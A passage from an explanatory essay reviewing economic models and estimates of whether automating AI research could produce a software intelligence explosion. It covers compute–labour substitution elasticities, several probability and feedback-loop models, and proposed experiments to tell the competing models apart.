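| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
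| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the right-hand column but not for the left. In the left-hand column, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers σ from 2.58 to just below 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also within one standard error of 1. The evidence that compute and labour are substitutes is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

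Whitfill and Wu don't say which equation is right. The first uses better data, but adding training compute as a control changed its estimate, which should not have happened if the equation were correctly specified. They also point out that they have data on only four companies, that they treat all labour as alike, and that most of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training runs over time.

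### Software progress with a fixed stock of chips

To see what the estimates imply, Whitfill and Wu suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed, so only better software can add AI researchers. Whether software progress then explodes depends on σ and on the returns to research, λ/β.

| σ between research compute and labour | Condition for explosive software progress |
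|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ/β × labour's exponent is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0 |

Estimates of λ/β for software are mostly around or above 1, so an explosion is plausible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β. A fixed human staff could then produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill's 2025 essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, puts compute's share of research at about two thirds. Counting compute as an input in a Cobb–Douglas function gives labour an exponent of a third, which cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. λ/β would have to exceed 3 to bring them above 1.

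Below 1, the exact value of σ still matters. If AI labour became unlimited while compute stayed fixed, and compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, research effort could rise at most by a factor of

1.5^(σ/(1 − σ)).

At σ = 0 the factor is 1, so extra researchers add nothing. The factor rises to 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and to about 30 at σ = 0.893, the unrounded lowest estimate for raw compute. A 30-fold increase in research effort could transform AI, even though the growth would eventually stop.

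In this scenario there are no new chips, so the frontier training run stays the same size and near-frontier experiments stop needing more compute. The two equations then describe the future in the same way and differ only in the value of σ inferred from past data. Progress could still exceed the limit if AI got better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, since the same chips would then support more useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu hold that skill constant.

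Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and more research might improve the method.

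### A probability that depends on its equations

In a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used one set of equations and drew the parameters at random. They estimated a probability of about 60 percent that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

The model is semi-endogenous and has a single quantity of research effort, which grows as software improves. It starts when AI can do all AI research. λ/β ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 around a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. The initial speed-up of research from automation also varies, as does how far software can improve before reaching its limits.

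A rough calculation shows how two of these parameters interact. Suppose software efficiency tripled each year before automation, λ is 1, and software has no ceiling. The table gives the initial speed-up needed to fit three years of software progress into one.

| λ/β | Initial speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 85 times |
| 0.8 | 4.7 times |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times |
| 3.6 | 1.1 times |

If the initial jump is large, three years of progress can therefore happen in one year, even when λ/β is below 1 and progress is already slowing.

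A model with one kind of research effort can represent a shortage of chips only by lowering a parameter, such as the initial speed-up. Treating compute as a separate input has a much larger effect. If λ/β is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, acceleration sustains itself in 58 percent of draws in the one-input model. With Cobb–Douglas research and a two-thirds share for compute, that falls to 8 percent. If compute and labour are complements, it falls to zero, because β is positive in every draw. The 60 percent therefore depends on the equations chosen, and an overall probability would also need a weight for each set of equations.

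Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects to another assumption these models share, that the speed of improvement is proportional to a power of the current level, A^m. Under that assumption, any lasting acceleration ends in a singularity. Ord replaces A^m with A × log A, so growth still accelerates without limit but the level is finite at every date. Random draws of m would never produce this outcome.

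Ord also finds that a singularity requires the time for one round of improvement to shrink rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If every round took three months, only four would fit into a year, so the total improvement that year would be finite. Developers might avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

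### Measuring the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, avoid choosing a production function for research. They ask how much the speed of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent. This *total elasticity* combines feedback loops much as Davidson and colleagues' loop gain does. If it exceeds 1, progress accelerates without more chips or people.

With one main loop, the condition becomes

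(λ/β) × (gain in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (gain in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures the capability of AI models on a single scale. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so λ/β is set to 1. Raising effective compute by a factor of e (about 2.7) adds around 6.5 points to the index. Acceleration therefore requires each extra point to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

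Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, measured gains from AI in engineering were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff have since reported working four times as fast with AI, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and a lower one would strengthen the paper's conclusion that progress was not yet self-sustaining. But the 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the most recent points have probably added more.

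The conclusion is sensitive to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which the paper takes from before the rise of coding agents. It assumes threefold growth a year, but one estimate it cites is tenfold. With research inputs still tripling, tenfold growth would make λ/β 2.1 and the threshold about 7 percent, below the paper's estimate of 9 percent. If the true gain for staff were twofold, that estimate would drop to about 4 percent and again fall short of the threshold.

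Their method can detect acceleration without determining σ, but σ still affects how long the acceleration lasts. If compute and labour are complements, each additional point of capability adds less research effort as AI labour becomes plentiful. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings on whether the two are complements inconclusive.

Efficiency gains may also add less capability in future. Cunningham and colleagues treat better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic advances help mainly in large training runs. Of a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If that pattern held, better algorithms would add much less capability for an AI developer whose compute had stopped growing. But the pattern might not hold if compute were fixed. Researchers may have developed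 algorithms for large runs because they expected large runs, and could look for different ones.

Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving quickly at optimising algorithms, where success is easy to check, but more slowly at the broader work that raises economic output.

### Cheaper AI workers and more capable ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of progress hides two requirements. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. Efficiency gains alone leave progress waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. Capability gains alone spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more tasks. With human staff and chips held constant, an explosion requires both

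efficiency growth/research input growth > 1

and

rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks/((1 − σ) × research input growth) > 1.

σ is the elasticity between research tasks, set to 0.61 as in GATE. The logarithm of efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and that of research inputs by 0.86, so the first ratio is 1.07.

For the second ratio, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. From the time people need for METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. These figures give a ratio of 3.45. The 60 percent estimate is fragile because it comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours.

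Tadepalli then draws the six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws, and efficiency has the lower ratio in 80 percent. Uncertainty about efficiency growth alone accounts for 45 percent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 2 percent for uncertainty about σ.

That 2 percent is not evidence that compute bottlenecks are unimportant, because Tadepalli draws σ only from values between 0 and 0.83 and his model includes compute only for running AI researchers. He acknowledges that leaving out experimental compute is a critical omission. At σ = 0 his second ratio is still about 1.35, so an explosion remains possible because AI keeps taking over the tasks that hold research back. In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ = 0 ends the acceleration at once because automation cannot replace experiments.

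Even within his equations, the first ratio depends on how he combines the evidence. His efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on falling prices for using AI models. That estimate alone would give a ratio of 1.36, while Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent figure alone would give 0.10. Counting experimental compute among research inputs raises the growth of those inputs to 1.15 and lowers his main ratio to 0.80.

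### Experiments that could separate the two equations

Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The question about doubling would probably not be informative enough. The next table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, again with compute's share at two-thirds.

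| Increase in labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 20 |

Doubling research labour could show whether compute and labour are perfect complements, but managers could hardly tell a gain of 20 percent from one of 30 percent. A hundredfold increase would make such differences easy to see. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could give one team 100 times as much AI labour.

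Companies may already be running an uncontrolled version of this experiment. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the agents' labour can substitute for experiments, algorithmic progress should speed up noticeably. Outsiders would need OpenAI's efficiency data to check whether it has.

One published test points towards a bottleneck, at least for current AI. METR gave agents increasing budgets to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers kept producing gains. Because the budgets covered both AI labour and computing for experiments, the test shows that the agents ran out of good ideas sooner than people did, rather than that they lacked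 computing power.

Researchers need a separate test of whether experiments must grow with frontier models. Ho and Whitfill suggest scaling studies as well as randomised compute budgets. Researchers could test the same set of ideas at several model sizes and record how often the ranking from small runs holds in large ones. Companies could also publish how much compute they used for experiments in each past year. Whitfill and Wu could then re-estimate their second equation using data in which the number of experiments actually varies.
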